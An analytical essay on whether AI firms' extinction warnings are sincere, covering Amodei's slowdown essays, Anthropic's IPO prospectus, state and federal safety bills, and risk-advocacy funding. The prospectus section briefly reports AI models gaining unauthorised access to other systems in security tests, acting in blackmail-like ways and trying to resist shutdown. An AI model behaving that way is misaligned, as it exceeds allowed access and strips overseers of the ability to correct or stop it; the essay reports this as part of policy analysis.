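Amodei, like the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind, did not sign. He said in September 2026 that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared experimenting on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The argument is serious but also convenient, because by his account a slowdown was pointless when Anthropic was a small company trying to catch OpenAI and became urgent once it had a huge business to protect.

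Torres argues more broadly that no group has done more to speed up AI than the people who fear it. Risk advocates founded AI companies and went to work for them, and one, Jaan Tallinn, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and joked that he might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Torres compares risk advocates who now want to guide policy to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain.

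The usual defence is that somebody will build AGI anyway, so careful people had better do it first. Someone who believed this would found a company, but so would someone who only wanted to get rich, so founding one doesn't show which motive a founder had. It does raise doubts about the founders' judgement, which some people in their own circle had from the start. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a response to OpenAI's launch, imagines a world whose leaders try to prevent a nuclear monopoly by sending every household instructions for building a bomb. OpenAI's founders had promised to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible, and the post argues that this is a poor plan for something that might kill everyone.

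### The slowdown essays

By September 2026 everybody in the argument had a great deal at stake. Six days before Amodei's first essay, *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) gave Anthropic's last private valuation as $965 billion. Bettors gave the company about a 60% chance of being worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Amodei then wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. That warning does not seem like an obvious way to reassure investors.

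Anthropic did have reasons to want a slower race, though, since a company that is falling behind benefits when everyone slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company had just been through a difficult period. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was disappointing by its own standards, while OpenAI's Astra impressed users.

A joint slowdown might also cost companies little. Amodei wrote that it would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". According to the Korean news report *“AI 속도 조절” vs “기술로 해결”* (정, 2026), he said at Dreamforce, a business software conference, that people were using only 5 to 10% of AI's potential value, so development and sales could continue. If companies all slow down, they can keep selling their current products and may save money on the next model. But by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic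 had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and it needs fast growth to pay for that.

Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed the essay on the day it appeared. Musk had conflicting interests, because Anthropic both competes with him and rents computing power from him. Altman had previously argued that regulation would hinder AI companies. But OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, so Altman was not endorsing an entirely new idea.

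Amodei published a second essay of warnings in late November, when Anthropic's shares were already trading, although Marcus's phrase "pre-IPO marketing" implies that the warnings should have faded after the sale. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit how fast AI may improve itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) highlighted the news that Anthropic had delayed some training. Amodei's essay counts against the simplest version of the marketing charge, although he still has a large interest in the company's share price.

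In the second essay, Amodei also in effect admits that a reputation for care helps Anthropic compete, which critics could use. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media, he says, sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is talking about safety practices, not predictions of doom, but the two are hard to separate in a company's image.

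Amodei also rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Some people who worry about extinction find this unsatisfying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

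Jensen Huang of Nvidia became the best-known opponent of a slowdown. At Dreamforce, where Amodei had spoken earlier, he said the country needed no new laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). In a CBS interview he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero and said of the people giving warnings that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but added that he did not know what the reasons were (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

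Huang also has interests of his own. Nvidia supplies the chips that frontier companies use, and Berkowitz reported that on the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy asked the government to block sales of the most advanced ones to China. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalled that Huang had recently advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks don't strictly conflict, but Huang's tone hardened once a slowdown was seriously proposed. His basic view has been steady since at least 2023, and Amodei's since 2013. Each man's statements therefore fit both his company's interests and his earlier opinions.

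Huang made one specific charge, that the companies are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". He probably meant antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. From outside, an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could look much like a cartel. But a cartel would not normally ask for the government to have the power to block its members' products, and Anthropic did ask for that.

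### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It also said that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had sometimes tried to resist shutdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted a further warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

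According to The State of AI, a website about the industry, existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and discussing it had helped to distinguish the company's products. Statements in a prospectus carry more legal risk, because officers and directors sign it and investors can sue over what it says. But companies also have a legal reason to list many risks, since a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue if the danger materialises. The length of the warnings therefore reflects legal caution at least as much as conviction.

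Mowshowitz read the filing and thinks that Anthropic played the danger down a good deal in order to look like a normal company, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. The filing mentions existential risk only briefly. The core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If talk of extinction impressed investors, Anthropic would have had reason to put more of it in the prospectus. The plan also supports Torres's argument, since the company proposes to race towards what Amodei says frightens him.

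Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic warned its views on safety might bring "political backlash". Critics tend to overlook this risk. Anthropic had already faced some backlash in February, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was not about extinction, so it is only indirect evidence of how much extinction warnings can hurt a company. Investors who dislike the warnings also have little power to end them, because a company that the founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

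### What they say in private

If executives were lying about the risk, they would presumably sound less worried in private. In about late 2023, an employee of a leading AI company told Lovely that they had discussed the question at length, in very private settings, with "basically everyone relevant" and had concluded that the concern is usually genuine. This testimony is useful but not independent, since an anonymous insider is vouching for other insiders. Lovely also cites reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page privately thinks AI could kill everyone and dismisses attempts to prevent it as "sentimental nonsense". If the reports are accurate, one of the most powerful people in the industry held the belief and never used it as a sales pitch.

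Emails among OpenAI's founders came out during Musk's legal fight with the company. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, objected to giving Musk control of the company, arguing that Musk might use AGI to become a dictator. The fear in these messages looks real, but much of it is fear that a competitor would win.

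Another email supports the critics more strongly. Early in 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI, though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk agreed. The founders were making a public promise of openness that they privately expected to withdraw. The email doesn't directly concern extinction, but it does show that they were capable of choosing a public message partly for its effect on hiring.

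Private emails and conversations can't rule out that people were selected for their fears or came to believe what benefited them. Musk was more likely to fund a founder who shared his fears, and Anthropic is more likely to hire a researcher who shares Amodei's. Sacrifices are somewhat better evidence. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

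The most recent evidence comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in late November. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Staff who have worked with a model can draw on that experience as well as their prior opinions, and those who own shares would lose money if the model were never sold. Sceptics can point out that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later without disaster. The new models are vastly more capable than GPT-2, but few people outside the companies have been able to examine them.

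## What companies did when binding rules were proposed

Legislators may act on a lobbying letter, so it has consequences that an executive's change of tone does not. The lobbying record is therefore a way to test whether companies support strict rules, as the capture claim predicts, or want lenient ones, as Calo suspects.

### A licence in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency would set safety standards, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke them. Altman wanted the rules to apply to companies like OpenAI and Google, and to exempt start-ups and open-source projects below some threshold of capability. Congress passed no such law, so nobody learned whether OpenAI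 would have supported a finished bill.

The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. During the drafting in 2022, some negotiators wanted these duties to apply to makers of general-purpose systems too, since customers could use those systems for high-risk purposes. In June 2023, five weeks after Altman's testimony, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied against this, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. The version the European Parliament approved that month gave makers of large general models a separate, shorter list of duties, an approach OpenAI told TIME it supported.

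This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than critics often claim. OpenAI did this lobbying the year before Altman's testimony, and the duties at issue concerned matters like documentation and human oversight, not extinction. A company could consistently want licences for dangerous future models and less paperwork for GPT-3. A better reason for suspicion is that, under OpenAI's preferred reading, a business that used a model to screen job applicants would have had to comply with the high-risk rules, while the company that built the model mostly would not. OpenAI was also asking for a rule that did not exist while resisting one that would soon have applied to a product it was selling.

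### Three state bills

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. This made the bill an early test of whether risk advocates and AI companies wanted the same law. California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were milder, at least as signed.

| Bill | Whom it covered | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
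| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | At first, developers who had spent over $100 million on training; in the end, those with revenue above $500 million | At first, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe; in the end, published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softened version in December 2025 |

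OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should make such rules. Daniel Kokotajlo and another former employee replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and many start-up founders also fought the bill, although it exempted nearly all start-ups. Musk supported it, even though it would have covered his company.

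In July 2024 Anthropic asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to drop a proposed regulatory agency and to bar the state from punishing companies before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies asked Newsom to sign. One reason Newsom gave for his veto was that the bill, which exempted small developers, covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

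SB 1047 doesn't fit the simple capture claim well. The bill was strict and fell almost entirely on large companies, as Altman had said regulation should, and most of those companies fought it. A critic could fairly answer that a licence would have protected the companies from competitors, whereas SB 1047 mainly exposed them to lawsuits. But the warnings had still helped to produce a bill that the companies then had to spend money and lose goodwill to defeat.

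SB 53, which Wiener wrote the next year, left out the shutdown and audit requirements, and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar rules from the EU or the federal government. The leading companies were already publishing much of what the law requires, and its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. Anthropic may even have gained, since competitors that published less now had to match it.

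Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that he worried New York's RAISE Act might hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that they had written it to exclude those companies. Before signing it, Governor Hochul obtained changes that brought the text close to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

The $500 million thresholds partly address the charge of regulatory capture, but according to an article in Lawfare, start-ups dispute whether the thresholds spare them much. A large customer might demand the same safety documents from every supplier, including those the law exempts, and a start-up that hopes to grow has to plan for exceeding the threshold. These costs are real, but much smaller than the cost of complying with a law that applies to the start-up directly.

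In 2026 risk advocates took the same kind of bill to Republican states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project had hired lobbyists in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee shortly before Republican legislators there introduced bills requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. The groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska in about ten weeks. The Trump administration worked against all three bills. Encode had also co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, so it has now campaigned for binding rules in at least four states.

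### Attempts to override the states

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of hundreds of proposed state bills and suggested a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. That spring, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's budget bill. They did so quietly, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and later said she had not known it contained the moratorium.

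The moratorium's opponents ranged from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, and 17 Republican governors signed a letter against it. Amodei also opposed it in The New York Times, calling it too blunt. Many opponents cared most about children's safety or states' rights. Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a compromise, a five-year moratorium with some exemptions, but it collapsed, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Two months after the vote, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

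A moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal law to replace them, would have freed large and small companies alike. Industry support for it therefore suggests that most companies prefer fewer rules, and is poor evidence that the industry wants to burden its rivals with compliance work.

### The White House accord

The federal government tried a voluntary approach in 2026. A draft executive order from May would have given it 90 days to review powerful models before release. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to PPC Land, he delayed after objections from the industry and Sacks, and the version he signed in June cut the review to 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that officials described the order as a voluntary collaboration with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

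Eight days later Amodei went further and proposed that the government require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic published a legislative framework at the same time. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges that California and New York already required safety plans, and proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators. It also asks for a federal law that would "surgically" override state laws on the safety matters it covers and leave subjects like child safety to the states.

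On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", which meant that no court would enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

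The accord is little evidence of whether the extinction warnings are sincere, because companies that give such warnings and companies that dismiss them both signed it. Sacks accuses Anthropic of trying to write its own regulation, yet he welcomed an arrangement under which six of the industry's richest companies police themselves. In early December the White House set deadlines for some of the promises. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

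### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's article, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would assess each company and its models, and would have to report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. The draft would also override some state laws.

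Any extinction scenario would exceed the casualty figure, but the word "imminent" poses a difficulty. Someone who fears that a model might escape human control at some unpredictable point after its release could rarely show that the disaster was about to happen. Developers could also pay their own evaluators, as companies pay their accountants, provided that the payment did not depend on the findings. The June framework, by contrast, had called for evaluators without financial ties to the developer, The Decoder reported, and a system for assigning them so that companies could not shop for a lenient one.

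Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim thought the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was, and read like Anthropic's business interests winning out over its concern for safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some risk advocates said they were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic promised to revise the text.

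Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped for, partly because ideas like pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody circulates their ideal law, but thinks a first draft sets the terms for later bargaining and that Anthropic's was a bad starting point. Amodei later said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, the draft shows what Anthropic's lobbyists thought the company wanted, which may be better evidence of its working priorities than an essay by its chief executive.

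Sacks attacked the draft from the opposite side. He allowed that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but complained that it counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post). California's threshold is ten times higher. A rough calculation supports him. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price falls as chips improve. If compute were the only test, the law would cover more small companies every year.

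Hashim thinks the draft demands too little, and Sacks thinks it covers too many companies. Both could be right, because a law can make many companies pay for evaluations and still almost never block a model. Such a law is close to what the capture claim predicts. People who wanted regulation on moral grounds (Yandle's "Baptists") thought the bill had been written by those who would profit from it (his "bootleggers").

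### Amodei's outline and who would pay for it

The essay that Amodei published on 30 November, six weeks after the leak, is much stricter than the October draft. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists its five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model. The embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed in September would become compulsory. A "speed limit" would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. The government could block both releases and internal training whenever the risk to the public was "unacceptable", subject to a defined procedure,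 whereas the October draft required an imminent danger.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that other leaders spoke up within hours. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". He argued that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

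The charge is plausible for the assessments and the evaluators. A fixed cost, such as the $10 million compliance bill in the earlier example, hurts a small company far more than a large one. Anthropic already assesses its models and has hosted embedded evaluators, so the law would add little to its expenses, while a new frontier developer would have to set up both from scratch. But the outline concerns frontier models, and a business that adapts a small model to sort its invoices is not training one. Whether the law would cover Sacks's small custom models depends on a definition that nobody has written yet, and Anthropic's October draft gave him some reason to worry.

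For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new and significantly more capable model to develop the next one. The company could still sell the model in the meantime. Anthropic says it already waits 14 days, so the law would add 46 to 76 days for each such model. That is a serious delay for a company that plans to have AI build better AI. A competitor whose models are well behind might face no delay until it caught up. This part of the outline therefore burdens the leading companies most, although they are the ones it would protect if the capture theory were right.

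The limit on industry-wide progress could preserve the leading company's advantage or help rivals catch up, depending on its design. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's scores 80. If the law lets every company improve by 20% a year, the scores after two years will be 144 and about 115, and the rival will never overtake. If the law instead sets a common ceiling of 120 for the first year, the leader can gain 20 points and the rival can gain 40 and draw level. Amodei has not chosen between these designs. The thresholds in Altman and Brockman's memo look more like ceilings, although a company with a large safety staff would find it easier to prove that its safeguards work.

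Developers of open models would probably suffer most among companies large enough to be covered. Testers can take into account the filters and monitoring around a closed model, but with an open model they have to assume that users will remove whatever safeguards they can. Developers of open models also see much less of what people do with them, so they would struggle to report incidents. These burdens follow from the danger Amodei describes, so they don't show a hidden motive, but they would also remove free alternatives to Anthropic's products. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small downloadable models too, so a law that exempted those models would address Sacks's objection but not that worry.

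Amodei also wants the government to stop exports of advanced chips to China, block Chinese access to foreign data centres and crack down on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. These measures would restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors and hardly limit Anthropic itself, so they fit the pattern of regulatory capture better than anything in the five principles. There is also a separate reason for them, since a slowdown that binds only American companies could let China take the lead. His support for them therefore doesn't show whether he is sincere or cynical.

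Congress may soon test the outline. Democrats have promised AI legislation and take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the administration to veto anything that passes. If a bill includes a broad power to block training, Anthropic's lobbying on that clause will be better evidence than the essay.

### Vague rules and concrete ones

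Critics can make a good case from this record if they drop the idea that the companies want strict law. Companies tend to praise rules that are voluntary, vague or years away, and to resist specific rules for products they already sell. By July 2024, 15 AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, and the White House (2024) announced that Apple had joined them. Three of the 15, OpenAI, Google and Meta, were fighting SB 1047 that summer. Voluntary promises let politicians announce that they have acted, which weakens the demand for a statute. As Calo suspected, a danger that is mostly in the future suits this approach.

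On this account, a company that cannot avoid legislation would next try to shape it. Licensing would appeal to such a company because existing licence holders know the regulators and can meet the standard, which they may have helped to write. Altman's testimony, the lobbying in Brussels and the October draft fit this pattern. OpenAI fits it especially well because it asked for a licence that did not exist, opposed SB 1047 and then sought relief from state laws.

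The extinction warnings do not explain this pattern well. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, which both dismiss the danger, fought these bills at least as hard as OpenAI did. Big companies in most industries resist costly rules without warning of extinction. If the warnings were meant to avoid binding law, Anthropic, the company that warned most, should have lobbied hardest against it. Instead it gave SB 1047 lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53 and opposed the moratorium. The October draft damages that record but does not reverse it, because even a weak bill would have imposed duties on Anthropic that no federal law did.

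The size thresholds are also evidence against regulatory capture. SB 1047's sponsors chose to exempt nearly every start-up, and a $500 million revenue threshold leaves most of the industry outside the later laws. A company that wanted to use regulation against small competitors would ask for low thresholds, so the suspicion of Anthropic's 10²⁵ compute threshold was justified. But Anthropic proposed in its framework to move from compute to measures of capability, because the computing power needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall. That reason is sensible, though the change could also bring more start-ups under the law.

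### Risk advocates against Anthropic

Many risk advocates support policies that no AI company could want. Yudkowsky has argued since 2023 for an international agreement to shut down large training runs everywhere. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, did not. The ban would allow current products but forbid what these companies raise money to build. Amodei rejects even a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

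The disagreement became a public fight on 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares. The Center for AI Safety released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The Center said more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

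Amodei signed this organization's one-sentence warning in 2023, and critics then described the organization as a vehicle for the industry's marketing. A marketing partner would be unlikely to attack Anthropic on the most sensitive day of a record share sale. The statement is not conclusive, however. Some of its signers want AI to advance faster and presumably object to Anthropic for other reasons. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, became an adviser to Musk's xAI in 2023, so a determined cynic could also see a competitor's interest here. And Yandle's bootleggers did not need the Baptists to like them. Anthropic could likewise benefit from other people's sincere warnings while those people campaigned against it. Still, the fight is evidence against the idea that risk advocates and AI companies are working to a common plan.

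## Who funds the warnings and who funds the attacks on them

Several journalists and researchers have traced the money behind the warnings, and a smaller number have traced the money behind the attacks on them. The Center for AI Safety accepted $5.2 million from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Four years later, in November 2026, the center called Anthropic unsafe. Some critics treat funding links like this as evidence that a few rich people paid to make the public afraid of AI.

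### Advisers in Congress

The best-known investigation, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), used documents and interviews to trace the salaries of more than a dozen AI advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks to Open Philanthropy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy paid the salaries through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it effectively created in 2022. Horizon's first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million.

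That is a small sum in Washington, but the fellows worked in influential offices. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the programme a conflict of interest because fellows might help write laws affecting companies with ties to their funder.

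Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not send fellows to particular offices. In a 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

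Politico's evidence shows that the donors had reach, because someone who spends a year in a senator's office can influence which dangers the senator hears about. Politico did not identify a clause that a fellow had put into a bill, and several offices said that senior staff supervised the fellows.

Open Philanthropy also paid for research at think tanks. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, and gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not final and said funders do not influence its conclusions.

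Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought such a licensing regime would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for frontier models would put costs on rich companies and spare start-ups. Anthropic had closer personal ties to Open Philanthropy than any other AI company, but its co-founder Jack Clark had said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The suspicion that Open Philanthropy's network was promoting licensing to benefit AI companies therefore fits OpenAI better, since Altman did want licences.

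### Signatures and careers

In May 2023 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, inviting him to "join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" in signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Tegmark's institute had organised the pause letter two months earlier, and Brena had signed it because he worried about jobs and personal data. He declined to sign the new statement. He had not known that both organisations had received money from Open Philanthropy, and he thought the links between them deserved more scrutiny.

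*Doom, Inc* (Brownell 2023), an investigation for the Canadian business site The Logic, uses this episode to argue that the year's open letters belonged to a coordinated and well-funded campaign. The Future of Life Institute confirmed that it had asked people in its network to sign, so there was some coordination. The shared donor is weaker evidence, because Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020, well before either letter. Bengio said he was not affiliated with either organisation and did not consider himself an effective altruist.

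Richard Sutton, another pioneer of AI, refused to sign the pause letter and called the statements "a concerted effort" to change which opinions the public finds acceptable. That criticism could apply to almost any petition signed by famous people. Sutton had also read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark and found their scenarios implausible, an objection that does not depend on whether anyone paid for the campaign.

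Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, told Brownell he thought that plentiful funding from effective altruists was influencing which fields and topics junior researchers chose. Suppose, for example, that five of ten young researchers worry about extinction and the other five about biased software. If donors pay for four jobs on extinction and universities pay for one on bias, journalists will later find four experts on extinction for every expert on bias. None of the researchers would have to say anything they did not believe, but worry about extinction would look more common than it was, which is a good reason to be careful when counting experts.

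Some advocates held their views before they received funding. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a former Green Party candidate, told Brownell that books he began reading in 2015 had convinced him AI was the defining issue of his generation. He had held that view for years when he received $104,000 in 2022 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is linked to effective altruism. The money helped him start AI Governance and Safety Canada.

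### Adding up the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology, has made the most ambitious attempt to add up the funding. She lists hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI and traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. By 2025 her estimate had passed $1 billion. Her work was the source of Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he claimed that the money had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign.

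The billion-dollar figure doesn't measure spending on publicity, because it includes an endowment, which pays for campaigning only when somebody spends it. Weiss-Blatt explained on X that two earlier summaries of public data gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, and that neither included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so one organisation accounts for roughly half of the result. The institute's money came from a gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made in 2021.

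In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a much larger estimate, $2.879 billion, in *Nearly $3 Billion*. About $2.034 billion of this, or 71%, is from Coefficient Giving. She left out about $868 million that she could have included. The total combines past grants, transfers between organisations, recommendations to other donors and future commitments. Adding these together can mislead in several ways, because the categories mean different things.

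Open Philanthropy gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave $104,000 to L'Allié, so a funding map that includes both grants may count some of the same money twice. The error grows when money passes through more organisations. A grant may also be counted twice if it appears once as an adviser's recommendation and again in the accounts of the donor who pays it. Compilers can avoid double counting by including only what leaves the original donors or only what reaches the final recipients.

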